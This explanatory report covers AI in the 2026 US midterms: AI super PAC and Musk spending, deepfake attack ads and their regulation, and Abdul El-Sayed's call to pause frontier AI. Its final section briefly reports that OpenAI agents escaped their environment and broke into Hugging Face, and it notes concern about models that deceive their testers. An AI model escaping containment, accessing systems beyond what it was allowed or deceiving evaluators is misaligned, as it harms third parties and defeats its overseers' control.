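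### Access, loyalty and fear

According to White, donors may spend small sums on near-certain winners because they care more about how the winners vote than about changing who wins. Campaign Legal Center argues more broadly that outside money affects who can run, who wins and whether officials later support laws that the donors oppose.

The crypto industry has a longer record of election spending than the AI industry. After crypto groups helped elect dozens of friendly lawmakers in 2024, Congress passed a law to promote stablecoins, tokens whose value is tied to the dollar. In 2026 crypto groups spent about $1 million on each of three House Democrats in fairly safe seats, Janelle Bynum, Steven Horsford and Derek Tran. All three had voted for that law and for the Clarity Act, the industry's other priority. They may have voted that way in the hope of support, or the industry may have supported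 them because they already agreed with it. Even though the industry had spent about half a billion dollars over two election cycles, the Senate voted in September against advancing the Clarity Act, with Democrats opposed.

Leading the Future's allies haven't yet faced a comparable vote in the new Congress. A useful test would be whether members it supported move toward preemption more often than members it ignored who had held similar positions.

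A super PAC can influence lawmakers through fear, even in races where it spends nothing. In 2024, after Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Brown's return in 2026, despite $64 million in crypto spending against him, made that threat less credible. White concludes that lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid.

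Neither of Brown's races is a good test of the threat, though, because he lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a terrible one. A Democrat who expects a close race in an ordinary year might still prefer not to face $64 million in attack ads. The damage to the crypto industry's relations with Democrats is more certain. Since the election, crypto lobbyists trying to repair those relations have met a "wall of resentment", according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026). The report put the spending to stop Brown at $55 million and said the industry was debating whether the campaign had been too aggressive.

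Leading the Future has made fewer such enemies because it spent so little against Democrats in November. In June, White told Michigan Public that AI groups' involvement was "a real experiment" in whether such money could sway races the way the companies wanted. The general election was only a limited test, since the largest network hardly took part in the races where its money could have mattered.

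### Rival accounts of the result

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. Graham's defeat and the strength of Democrats who want tougher rules support that description. But most of the Republicans Public First backed in close races also lost, and it spent more on Bores than its rival spent on any candidate. Public First was itself a participant in the election, and its side won mostly for other reasons.

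According to Stan's summary of its report, WIRED judged that Leading the Future had not really affected the midterms. This fits the November evidence better. The network's roughly $10 million equaled about 0.3 percent of the outside general-election spending that PaidForPolitics counted, so it was unlikely to make a noticeable difference.

Leading the Future does not appear to have published a comparable account. Fairshake, which also has Andreessen Horowitz as a major backer, gave the more combative reply. Its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, said it was "proud to have helped" Ricketts and warned that members of Congress could either protect consumers and jobs or "fight progress". Leading the Future could make a similar defense, since its allies in safe seats all won and it still has more than $20 million.

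That defense is weaker if success is judged by policy. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argued that AI had not decided most people's votes but that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely. On this view, Leading the Future suffered a serious setback, though its spending did little to cause it.

Further filings will change some of these numbers, but the amounts for each candidate should move only slightly, because super PACs must report large independent expenditures within a day or two near an election. Late reports have already raised the total for Graham from $4.8 million to $5.2 million. Regular reports covering the period through November 23 were due on December 3, and they can show who gave in the last weeks and how much money each committee has left. Year-end reports are due on January 31, 2027. None of these filings will identify the donors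 to Public First's parent nonprofit.

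## Elon Musk's spending and its consequences for xAI

Elon Musk gave far more to the midterm campaign than all the AI super PACs spent on it. He runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. He donated almost $500 million to Republican causes, with nearly half going to a single Senate race, which the Republican lost.

### What makes up the total

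Published totals for Musk's midterm spending range from about $445 million to $515 million, mainly because they draw on different records. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) gave $445.6 million, based on federal filings up to October 14. *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that the *New York Times* reached $474 million by adding state and tax records. Musk gave about $16 million to state efforts and $12 million to two national groups that help elect Republican governors and attorneys general. Those groups report to the tax authorities instead of the FEC, so the state and national gifts together probably account for nearly all of the $28 million difference.

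Filings in early December added another $40.9 million. That brings the federal figure to the $486 million that Bloomberg reported, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), and the *Times* count to CNBC's $515 million, which Porter (2026) cited in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed*. Neither total seems to subtract a $20 million refund that Musk received from his own super PAC after the election. Subtracting it lowers the broader total to about $495 million.

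Even that figure is approximate. Musk also gave to groups that don't name their donors, and counting those gifts would raise the total. The *Times* count starts on January 1, 2025, so it may include some money for a Wisconsin Supreme Court race that spring, which had nothing to do with the midterms.

| Recipient in the *Times* count | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| America PAC, Musk's own super PAC | $216 million | Turnout work and advertising for Republicans |
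| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million | Senate Republicans, with $158 million passed on to a group supporting Ken Paxton in Texas |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million | House Republicans |
| Other Republican groups and candidates | About $44 million | Includes $10 million for Paxton and $10 million for Nate Morris in Kentucky |
| State efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin | About $16 million | Mostly Texas |

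The two leadership funds are super PACs allied with the party's leaders in Congress, and unlike official party committees, they can accept unlimited sums from one person. Federal law also limits an individual's donations to a congressional candidate to $3,500 per election, so Musk could support Paxton on this scale only through outside groups. Texas has no such limit for state offices. Musk gave Governor Greg Abbott $5 million, which made him Abbott's largest donor of the cycle, according to the campaign of Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa.

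On September 9, as Republicans opened a midterm convention in Dallas, Musk gave the Senate Leadership Fund $75 million. The next day, the fund sent the same amount to Texas PAC, a group founded a few weeks earlier to support Paxton. Musk gave the fund another $83 million on September 23, which it sent to Texas PAC a day later. Siegel, Lennon and Demissie (2026) traced both transfers in *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP's hopes in Texas Senate race*. The matching sums and close dates make it reasonable to count the full $158 million as Musk's spending on Paxton. The arrangement also allowed the fund to support Paxton without taking money away from other Republicans in close races.

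Musk's 2026 total of $495 million is roughly 70 percent more than the about $290 million he spent on the 2024 election. It isn't directly comparable to the AI super PACs' $79 million, which is spending on candidates, because Musk's total is donations, some of which paid for things like staff and door-knocking. The spending of America PAC, one of the groups Musk funded, is a closer match. *Midterms* (Dina, 2026) describes a CNBC analysis which found that America PAC reported spending nearly $87 million across 44 federal races, slightly more than all the AI super PACs together.

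Musk spent about $224 million in Texas alone. On election night, White counted $112 million in combined spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs across all the general-election races they had entered.

### His return to Republican politics

In May 2025 Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending. His candidate had just lost the expensive Wisconsin court race, and he was about to leave the Trump administration, where he had led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a group set up to cut federal spending. A month later he fell out with Trump in public over the president's tax and spending bill, and he considered starting a new party.

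The pause in his giving lasted two months, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Said He'd Stop Political Spending*. By late 2025 he was writing large checks for Republican congressional campaigns again, as Nightingale (2025) reported in *Elon Musk goes all-in on helping GOP win midterms*, citing Axios. Most of the money came the following summer and fall. He gave more than $276 million between July and early October 2026, according to the AP story in MPR News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). America PAC was aiming to raise up to $120 million that summer, according to The Standard's *Musk super PAC wades into US midterms*. Musk eventually gave it about twice that amount.

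Musk gave several reasons for supporting Republicans, none of them about AI policy. Early in the year he backed a bill to require voter ID and sharply restrict mail voting, according to Legal Insurrection's *Elon Musk Pours Millions Into GOP 2026 Midterm Fight* (2026). A spokesman for America PAC said that Democratic victories could make the country "socialist, woke and borderless".

Musk gave his fullest explanation in a post on X four days before the vote. He wrote that if Democrats won the presidency and both chambers in 2028, they would make Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia states, legalize everyone living in the country illegally and enlarge the Supreme Court. He thought this would give them permanent control, and that 51 Republican senators in 2029 could prevent it. *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses* (Commander, 2026) quotes him as writing,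 "Other reasons are irrelevant compared to this one." Senators elected in 2026 will still be in office in 2029, so the 2026 races mattered to that goal. Republicans will have 44 seats in the new Senate and would need to gain seven in 2028 to reach 51.

Donors don't always state their main reason for giving, but Musk's choice of races also suggests that AI policy was not a priority. Leading the Future sought friendly legislators in both parties, mostly in safe seats, while Musk supported only Republicans and concentrated on one Senate seat they might lose. That would have been a poor way to spend $212 million if he was trying to shape AI law.

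Musk's record on AI regulation is also mixed. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that much of the industry opposed and the governor vetoed. In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, which requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. Musk could also discuss the subject with Trump without making it a campaign issue. On September 29, 2026, he stood with the president and other technology executives outside the White House after a meeting on AI. He may well have expected a Republican Senate to be better for his companies, including xAI, but that interest is broader than the one behind the AI super PACs.

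### Where the money went and who won

Musk's largest investment failed. Paxton, the Texas attorney general, lost to James Talarico by about 12 points, despite roughly $212 million from Musk. Abbott lost by about 7 points. In Kentucky, Musk gave $10 million in January to a super PAC supporting Nate Morris for the Republican Senate nomination, but Andy Barr, whom the cryptocurrency industry backed, won the nomination. Musk also gave to political groups active in Alaska, where Republican Senator Dan Sullivan lost his seat.

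Counts of Musk's wins and losses appear to conflict. On the morning after the election, CNBC found that Republicans had lost 29 and won three of the 44 races in which America PAC had spent money, with 12 undecided. The BBC later found that 44 of the 106 candidates Musk had backed lost, so 62 won.

The difference is probably due to safe seats, which raised Musk's overall figure as they had Fairshake's. America PAC concentrated on close races, and Republicans would have won only 15 of the 44 even if they had won all 12 undecided ones. If the BBC's 106 candidates include all 44 in those races, at least 47 of the other 62 won. Most of them were presumably Republicans in safe districts who needed little help.

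Measures based on dollars are more striking but depend heavily on Texas. More than 99 percent of the traceable money Musk put into decided races went to races he lost, according to a Wired report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Set $400 Million of Elon Musk’s Money On Fire* (2026). CNBC's figure for America PAC alone was 93 percent. More than half of America PAC's reported spending opposed Talarico in Texas, so if Paxton had won there, most of its money would have gone to races its side won, even with every other result unchanged. The main Republican super PACs did about as badly.

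Musk's money may have helped Paxton in Texas, even though he lost. Paxton raised only $18 million in the third quarter, compared with Talarico's $64 million, and would have had far fewer ads without outside help. But about 6 percent of Texas voters would have had to switch to Paxton for him to win. Research on campaign spending gives little reason to think that even $212 million could change that many votes, especially against a well-funded opponent. Total ad spending in the race passed $500 million, and voters who have already seen hundreds of ads are unlikely to learn much from another one.

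Musk's spending may also have lost Paxton some votes. Talarico told voters that Musk was "trying to buy Texas" and accused him of trying to acquire a state park, but offered no evidence of a deal between Musk and Texas politicians. Talarico's campaign had not originally planned to run against Musk, because many Texans admired Musk as an entrepreneur, so it is hard to tell whether the attacks persuaded anyone who wasn't already voting for Talarico.

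### xAI's place in SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023. It took over his social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026. Grok, X and xAI's data centers are therefore part of SpaceX, whose shares now trade on the stock market. Tesla is a separate company, though it agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired it.

That structure gives xAI a wealthy owner, but it also ties the AI business to a company that depends on the government for much of its work. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar ones to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In April the Space Force had assigned SpaceX launches worth an expected $5.9 billion, about 30 times as much. A dispute with the government over Grok could now put pressure on the rocket business, and a dispute over rockets could affect xAI's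 funding.

Federal agencies can also buy Grok for 42 cents per agency under a September 2025 agreement. The agreement gets Grok into government offices, where xAI hopes to sell more expensive services later. The offer runs until March 2027, soon after the new Congress takes office, and the administration decides whether to renew it. Congress could bar agencies from buying Grok by adding a condition to a spending bill, but Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

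State and local officials have more influence over xAI's data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. The company built its first large one, Colossus, in a former appliance factory in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines. It ran turbines before it had an air pollution permit, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need one. Residents and environmental groups objected, saying the exhaust worsened the already poor air in nearby Black neighborhoods. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. xAI later installed more across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a state agency issues the permits.

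The midterms had little effect on those permits. Republicans kept the governorship in Tennessee, and Mississippi does not elect a governor until 2027. The federal Environmental Protection Agency, which sets national limits on turbine pollution, still answers to Trump. A congressional committee could question the agency about its treatment of xAI but could not revoke a permit. Hinojosa's promised halt to new data center approvals would apply only in Texas, so it would not affect the Memphis sites.

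California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations in January 2026 after X users got Grok to produce sexualized images of real people, including children. Neither investigation depends on who controls Congress. Federal law already requires social networks to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress passed that law almost unanimously in 2025, so xAI could not have counted on a Republican majority to block tighter rules on such images.

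The new majority matters more for federal preemption, which could free xAI from state rules like the California one it is fighting in court. Democrats can now keep a preemption bill from reaching a vote, or demand stronger federal rules in return. This affects every large AI developer, and a Democratic victory would have had the same effect even if Musk had given nothing.

### Since the election

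Tesla and SpaceX shares each fell nearly 4 percent on November 4, while the market as a whole rose. Dina reported the drop alongside Musk's losses in Texas, where both companies are based. Investors may have worried about investigations or Musk's standing in Washington, but other technology shares also fell after the election, and one day of trading isn't enough to separate these causes. The drop is also weak evidence about xAI, which is only one part of SpaceX and doesn't belong to Tesla.

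Musk joked on election night that his "election-interfering space lasers" had failed. At a *New York Times* conference on November 18, he said he felt "pretty foolish about having spent so much money", though he added that Republicans might have done much worse without it. He described himself as ideologically moderate and said "I'm not MAGA", referring to Trump's political movement. Two years earlier he had called himself "dark MAGA" (Sataua, 2026, *Elon Musk went from ‘dark MAGA’ to ‘not MAGA’*).

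Musk also sounded conciliatory about Texas, calling Hinojosa "quite moderate" and predicting that things would be fine. Before the election, she had gone to court for more than 1,000 pages of communications between Musk and Abbott's office. A judge ruled in her favor in October, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. She will become governor in January, and Musk has good reason to avoid a quarrel with her while his two largest companies are based in the state.

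Democrats have promised broad investigations of Musk's businesses and his ties to Trump, according to Porter. These remain promises for now, because Republicans chair the committees until the new Congress meets in January. Democratic-led committees can then issue subpoenas without the president's approval. Shortly before the vote, Trump said he would protect Musk if Democrats investigated him. Trump could tell federal agencies to withhold documents, but he has much less power to shield a private company from a subpoena.

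Much of this scrutiny would have come without the donations. Democrats had objected to DOGE since early 2025, and in October 2026 a federal judge ruled that its access to sensitive government data was illegal. A Democratic House would almost certainly have investigated that access anyway. The donations also give committees a reason to ask whether Musk received anything in return, and probably make Democrats less willing to compromise with him. An inquiry into DOGE could extend to xAI if investigators asked whether Grok had been trained on government data, as Democratic lawmakers did in 2025.

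A possible merger of SpaceX and Tesla could expose xAI more directly. *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Democrats had signaled close scrutiny of the deal and that Musk was trying to complete it quickly. Mergers are reviewed by federal antitrust officials, who will work for Trump until January 2029. Congress does not vote on mergers, so Democrats could not block the deal on their own, but they could hold hearings and demand documents, which might delay it or make shareholders nervous.

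Alex Keena, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, told Rogelberg that Musk's money could still pay off, because large donors influence what a party talks about as well as who wins. The Republican Party depends on Musk, who gave nearly three times as much as the next largest donor. Stephen Voss of the University of Kentucky told Commander that Republicans had become more vulnerable to the whims of a few very rich people as they lost upper-middle-class supporters. It is less clear whether that dependence helps xAI, because Republicans will be in the minority in both chambers and Musk has said he would spend less if he could do it again.

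## AI-generated attack advertisements

Campaigns argued over AI in 2026 and also used it to make ads. In an early example, on October 17, 2025, during a federal government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) posted a 30-second video on X and YouTube in which Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grins and repeats, "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said those words to a reporter from Punchbowl News, but no footage of him saying them existed, so the committee made some with AI. WUFT's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) called the video a deepfake, a term for realistic synthetic footage of a real person doing or saying something they did not.

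The committee put a small "AI generated" tag in one corner of the ad. Its spokesperson told critics that "AI is here and not going anywhere", according to WBUR (2025). The ad quoted Schumer accurately, but he had been explaining why he thought Democrats were winning the argument over health care. The grin and the repetition made him seem to enjoy the shutdown itself.

### Ads from the 2026 campaign

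James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was a frequent target. In March the NRSC released a video of a synthetic Talarico reading old posts from his X account in front of a Texas flag. The posts were real, but the synthetic Talarico also commented on them, saying "So true. So true" (Reuters, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026).

In June the conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads that departed further from what Talarico had said. One shows him in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about "changing the gender of all your offspring". Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, compared the ads with his statements. Talarico had expressed love for the transgender children who came to the state capitol to speak for themselves, but he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another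 ad shows him rolling out a welcome mat for armed men at the border. He had spoken of a welcome mat, but also of "a lock on the door", which the ad left out.

Facebook had shown the Citizens for Sanity ads roughly 1.4 million times by June 22, to a smaller number of people. Talarico's spokesman said his opponents were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI" because they could not win on the facts.

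Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, had used AI-generated video since January, when he released a clip of Senator John Cornyn, his rival for the nomination, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Deseret News (2026) called the clip "obviously fabricated". In a later Paxton ad, a realistic Talarico defaces a Bible with a crayon and recites, "In the beginning God was non-binary", before God creates six genders. Talarico had said in 2021 that God is nonbinary and that science recognizes six biological sexes. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) described a Paxton ad, apparently the same one, as combining real remarks with altered wording. This mix makes the ad harder to rebut than a pure invention, because Talarico could not simply deny having said such things.

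*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) collected examples from other states. In Georgia, the Republican super PAC Senate Leadership Fund ran a series of ads showing Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. The ads mocked his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup, but the scenes were invented and had no AI label. Ossoff called the ads a slippery slope toward "the destruction of truth in political debate" and wanted them taken down.

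In Michigan, an ad by the super PAC Front Line Action showed a fake family photograph of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate, with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in face veils. Another scene showed El-Sayed playing a board game whose cards included "Death to America". The group said the ad was "grounded in" his public statements and in reporting about him and his associates, a much looser standard than quoting him. Unlike the Georgia series, this ad disclosed its use of AI in writing and aloud.

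Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, used an AI-generated ad to attack Josh Shapiro over data centers. In the ad, a synthetic Shapiro says, "This ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers." He then repeats Garrity's accusation as a boast, saying that he fast-tracked data centers after their backers gave him $5 million. Shapiro's spokesman called the ad "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit".

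Democrats used AI much less, at least in the ads that researchers have identified. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a video from Representative Josh Gottheimer's unsuccessful campaign for governor of New Jersey, in which a likeness of Gottheimer fights Trump in a boxing ring. Viewers were unlikely to mistake this for real footage, whereas some could easily have believed that Schumer spoke the quoted words on camera.

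### Counting the ads

The most systematic count of AI-generated ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* gave the first results in May, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) updated them in September. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported the October count. After the election, a short item by Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), gave a last figure, which probably continues the same series.

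| Date of count | Ads | Spending | Share of ads from the Republican side | Share of ads without an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | Most | Over 70% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given |

The project includes an ad if it carries an AI disclaimer, if journalists or AdImpact have reported that it contains AI content, or if project staff spot likely AI visuals and the team confirms them. It covers broadcast television, streaming television and online ads. The dollar figures are AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors paid to show the ads, and they exclude production costs, which may have been very low.

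This method misses ads that used AI inconspicuously, such as to fill in a background, and the project calls its totals an undercount. Searching for disclaimers also finds labeled ads more easily than unlabeled ones, so the true share without a label is probably higher than 70 percent. The partisan gap could be somewhat exaggerated if Democrats used AI in ways that nobody noticed, though it seems too large for that to explain all of it.

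The $187 million also covers more than deepfakes. The count includes an ad that "enhances" real footage, one with an invented speech, and a spot by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, about a Tooth Fairy who can't afford to leave money under pillows.

Deck put the 2026 spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. That implies a 2024 total of about $60,000, which may partly reflect how few such ads anyone identified that year, but spending clearly rose a lot. Tuquero cited a November 2025 study that found campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they feared backlash from voters and the press. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told her that Trump's regular use of AI images had helped normalize the practice.

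### Federal rules

No federal law specifically regulates AI in political ads. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write new rules and instead issued guidance that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The ban mainly stops candidates from pretending to act for an opponent's campaign in a way that damages the opponent. Paxton's ad attributed words to Talarico that he had not said, but the ban would be hard to apply if viewers could see that Paxton had paid for the ad.

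A Senate bill introduced in July 2026, U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026), would add AI-generated content to the text of that ban. This change would largely confirm what the FEC has already said, so it might not affect attack ads that name their real sponsor. The bill will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has acted only on phone calls. In early 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in a voice resembling Joe Biden's. Days later, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), the commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. Callers may still use them if the recipient has agreed to it. In the summer of 2024, the FCC proposed making broadcasters announce when a political ad contained AI content, but it never adopted the rule.

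An older broadcasting law also bars stations from censoring a candidate's own ad, so a Texas station could not have rejected Paxton's for being misleading. But stations can refuse ads from super PACs, so Georgia stations could have dropped the Senate Leadership Fund's series, as Ossoff asked.

### State laws, courts and platforms

By October, four states prohibited certain uses of deepfakes in political ads and another 27 required disclosure, according to Solender. The 2026 ads tended to carry labels only where state law required them. Front Line Action included disclosures twice in Michigan, which requires them, while the Ossoff ads had none in Georgia, which does not.

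*AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, lists New Mexico and Mississippi among the states that require AI-generated political ads to carry a label viewers can see or hear. Colorado and Washington also require one in the file's metadata, where software can read it.

FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* pointed out that many of the laws apply only near an election, often in the last 60 or 90 days. Texas makes it a crime to publish a deceptive political deepfake in the 30 days before a vote. In 2026 that period began on October 4, months after the Citizens for Sanity ads. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that much of the damage would be done by then.

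Enforcement has been slow and usually depends on whether an ad is satire. Oregon's secretary of state began investigating Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican congressional candidate who had posted a series of AI videos. OPB (2026) described him as a test case for the state's two-year-old disclosure law, but by then he had lost his primary. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Blakeman ad for lacking the required label, and Blakeman replied that it was satire.

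California tried the strictest approach and lost in court. One 2024 law restricted distributing deceptive election content in the months around a vote, and another required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had imitated Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of one of her campaign ads, sued. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and Musk's X later joined the challenge.

In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down both laws. He held that the first violated the First Amendment because it restricted speech based on its content and covered far more than it needed to. It allowed parody only with a label, and in Kohls's case the required label would have filled the screen. The second law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment ruling leaves more room for modest labeling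 rules than for bans, but it gives makers of political deepfakes a reason to call them satire.

Google and Meta require advertisers to disclose realistic AI content in political ads, and then tell viewers about it. These rules cover paid ads, but campaigns also publish many videos as ordinary posts, where labeling is less consistent. The Texas Tribune (2026) found YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice on a parody of Trump as a baby, but no disclosure on a more sophisticated video Cornyn had posted of his primary opponent, Wesley Hunt, as a show dog.

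### Experiments on persuasion, labels and backlash

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed invented political scandals to a representative sample of 5,750 Americans. Up to half of those who saw a deepfake found it credible. People who read the same story as a headline or heard it as audio believed it about as often. AI's main advantage for attack ads may therefore be that it lets anyone make a vivid scene for almost nothing.

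A viewer can believe an ad without changing their vote. The best benchmark for the effect on votes comes from ordinary ads. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 of them on about 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, measured soon after viewing. No comparable experiment has tested the deepfakes that campaigns ran in 2026, so their effect could be larger or smaller.

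Labels on AI-generated ads do less than lawmakers hope. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of about 670 people watched a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Warnings that the video was a deepfake reduced its influence but did not remove it, even among people who believed the warning. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor similarly told Axios that viewers may keep a bad feeling about a politician after recognizing an ad as synthetic.

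In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, whether or not people were told that AI had written them. This result applies only partly to attack ads, because readers could judge the arguments on their merits. Knowing that Talarico never sang the song should matter more than knowing who wrote an argument.

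Evidence is mixed on whether using AI in an ad hurts its sponsor's standing with voters. In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people ads for invented candidates. An AI label made viewers trust the ad's sponsor less, particularly when the ad was an attack. But *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2025), by Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke, found no significant loss of favorability for real parties that used AI deceptively. Its three studies included more than 7,600 Americans, who strongly disapproved of such deception and became more supportive of strict AI regulation after reading about it.

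The second result is probably the better guide to November. People who know nothing about an invented candidate have little besides the label to judge by, while most voters in Texas already had a view of Paxton and his party. The result also raises the possibility that deceptive ads increased hostility to AI in general without doing their sponsors much harm. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought Paxton was taking a needless risk and told Axios he would probably do better "just letting the quotes speak for themselves".

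Another worry is that politicians will dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Nate Persily of Stanford considers this a bigger danger than voters being fooled by fakes. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Politicians regained some support when they falsely claimed that a written report of a scandal was misinformation, but the same claim did not work against video. The data predate the spread of realistic AI video, so the tactic may work better now.

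### Whether any ad changed a result

No 2026 result can be traced to an AI-generated ad. Two weeks before the election, Solender described such ads against six Democrats, at least five of whom won: Talarico, Ossoff, El-Sayed, Shapiro and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York. They may still have lost votes because of the ads. Talarico won by about 12 points, and he would have kept most of that lead even if deepfakes had shifted several times as many votes as an ordinary ad does in experiments.

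Republican groups paid for most of the AI ads, but Republicans lost heavily in races with and without them, so it would be just as wrong to credit the winners' success to a backlash against the ads. The same problem affects an earlier apparent backlash, in a 2025 school board race near Columbus, Ohio, because Democrats did well generally that autumn. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* reports that three Republican-endorsed men in that race released AI clips of their Democratic-backed opponents saying outrageous things, and that all three lost.

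## Abdul El-Sayed and the call to pause frontier AI

Abdul El-Sayed, whom a super PAC had attacked with an AI-generated family photograph, won Michigan's open Senate seat. He wants the government to halt work on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and construction of new AI data centers. He also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

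### His proposals from June to October

El-Sayed, an epidemiologist, did not initially call for a pause. His June platform, Abdul for U.S. Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), proposed public ownership of half of the largest AI companies and an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration to test frontier models before release. It mentioned pausing AI only as a power that an international treaty should include.

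He went further on September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. El-Sayed responded with a video in which he backed a pause and said that companies might create products that "could mean the demise of humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). Two days later, he discussed the subject with Michigan State University students at a town hall (Roth, *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*, 2026).

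El-Sayed released his most detailed plan on October 13, three weeks before the election. Abdul for U.S. Senate's *AI Under Control* (2026) proposed freezing the training and release of "the most powerful AI systems" until safety rules and a way to enforce them exist. The pause would have no set end date, and independent scientists would have to certify safety before it ended. New AI data centers would have to wait too.

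El-Sayed worded that condition in two ways. The plan's introduction calls for no further AI development until guardrails ensure that "all risks to human safety are eliminated". No developer could meet that standard, so the pause would effectively be permanent. The proposal itself asks only for rules, enforcement and the scientists' approval, which might take a few years. The length of the pause would then depend on who chose the scientists and how much risk they accepted.

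El-Sayed would permanently ban any AI that "outthinks humans across most tasks or could escape human control". The second criterion could cover existing systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work. El-Sayed would also ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI, because he fears it could lead to superintelligence without anyone noticing.

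A new cabinet-level agency would enforce these rules. It could inspect labs, block releases and order a shutdown. Developers would have to prove that their systems were safe, and cloud and data center operators would have to cut off a system's access when lawfully ordered to. If a model escaped its test environment or deceived its testers, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the government.

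### AI's place in the campaign

In October, El-Sayed's website listed three priorities: getting money out of politics, "Money in Your Pocket", and Medicare for All. AI was not one of them, though he returned to it throughout the year. In January he published terms for data center developers, and by June AI regulation had become a flashpoint in the Democratic primary, according to *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* (Gibbons, 2026). His rivals proposed guardrails instead of public ownership. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*, an earlier profile of one rival, described the rival's AI agenda as centered on data centers and their effect on electricity.

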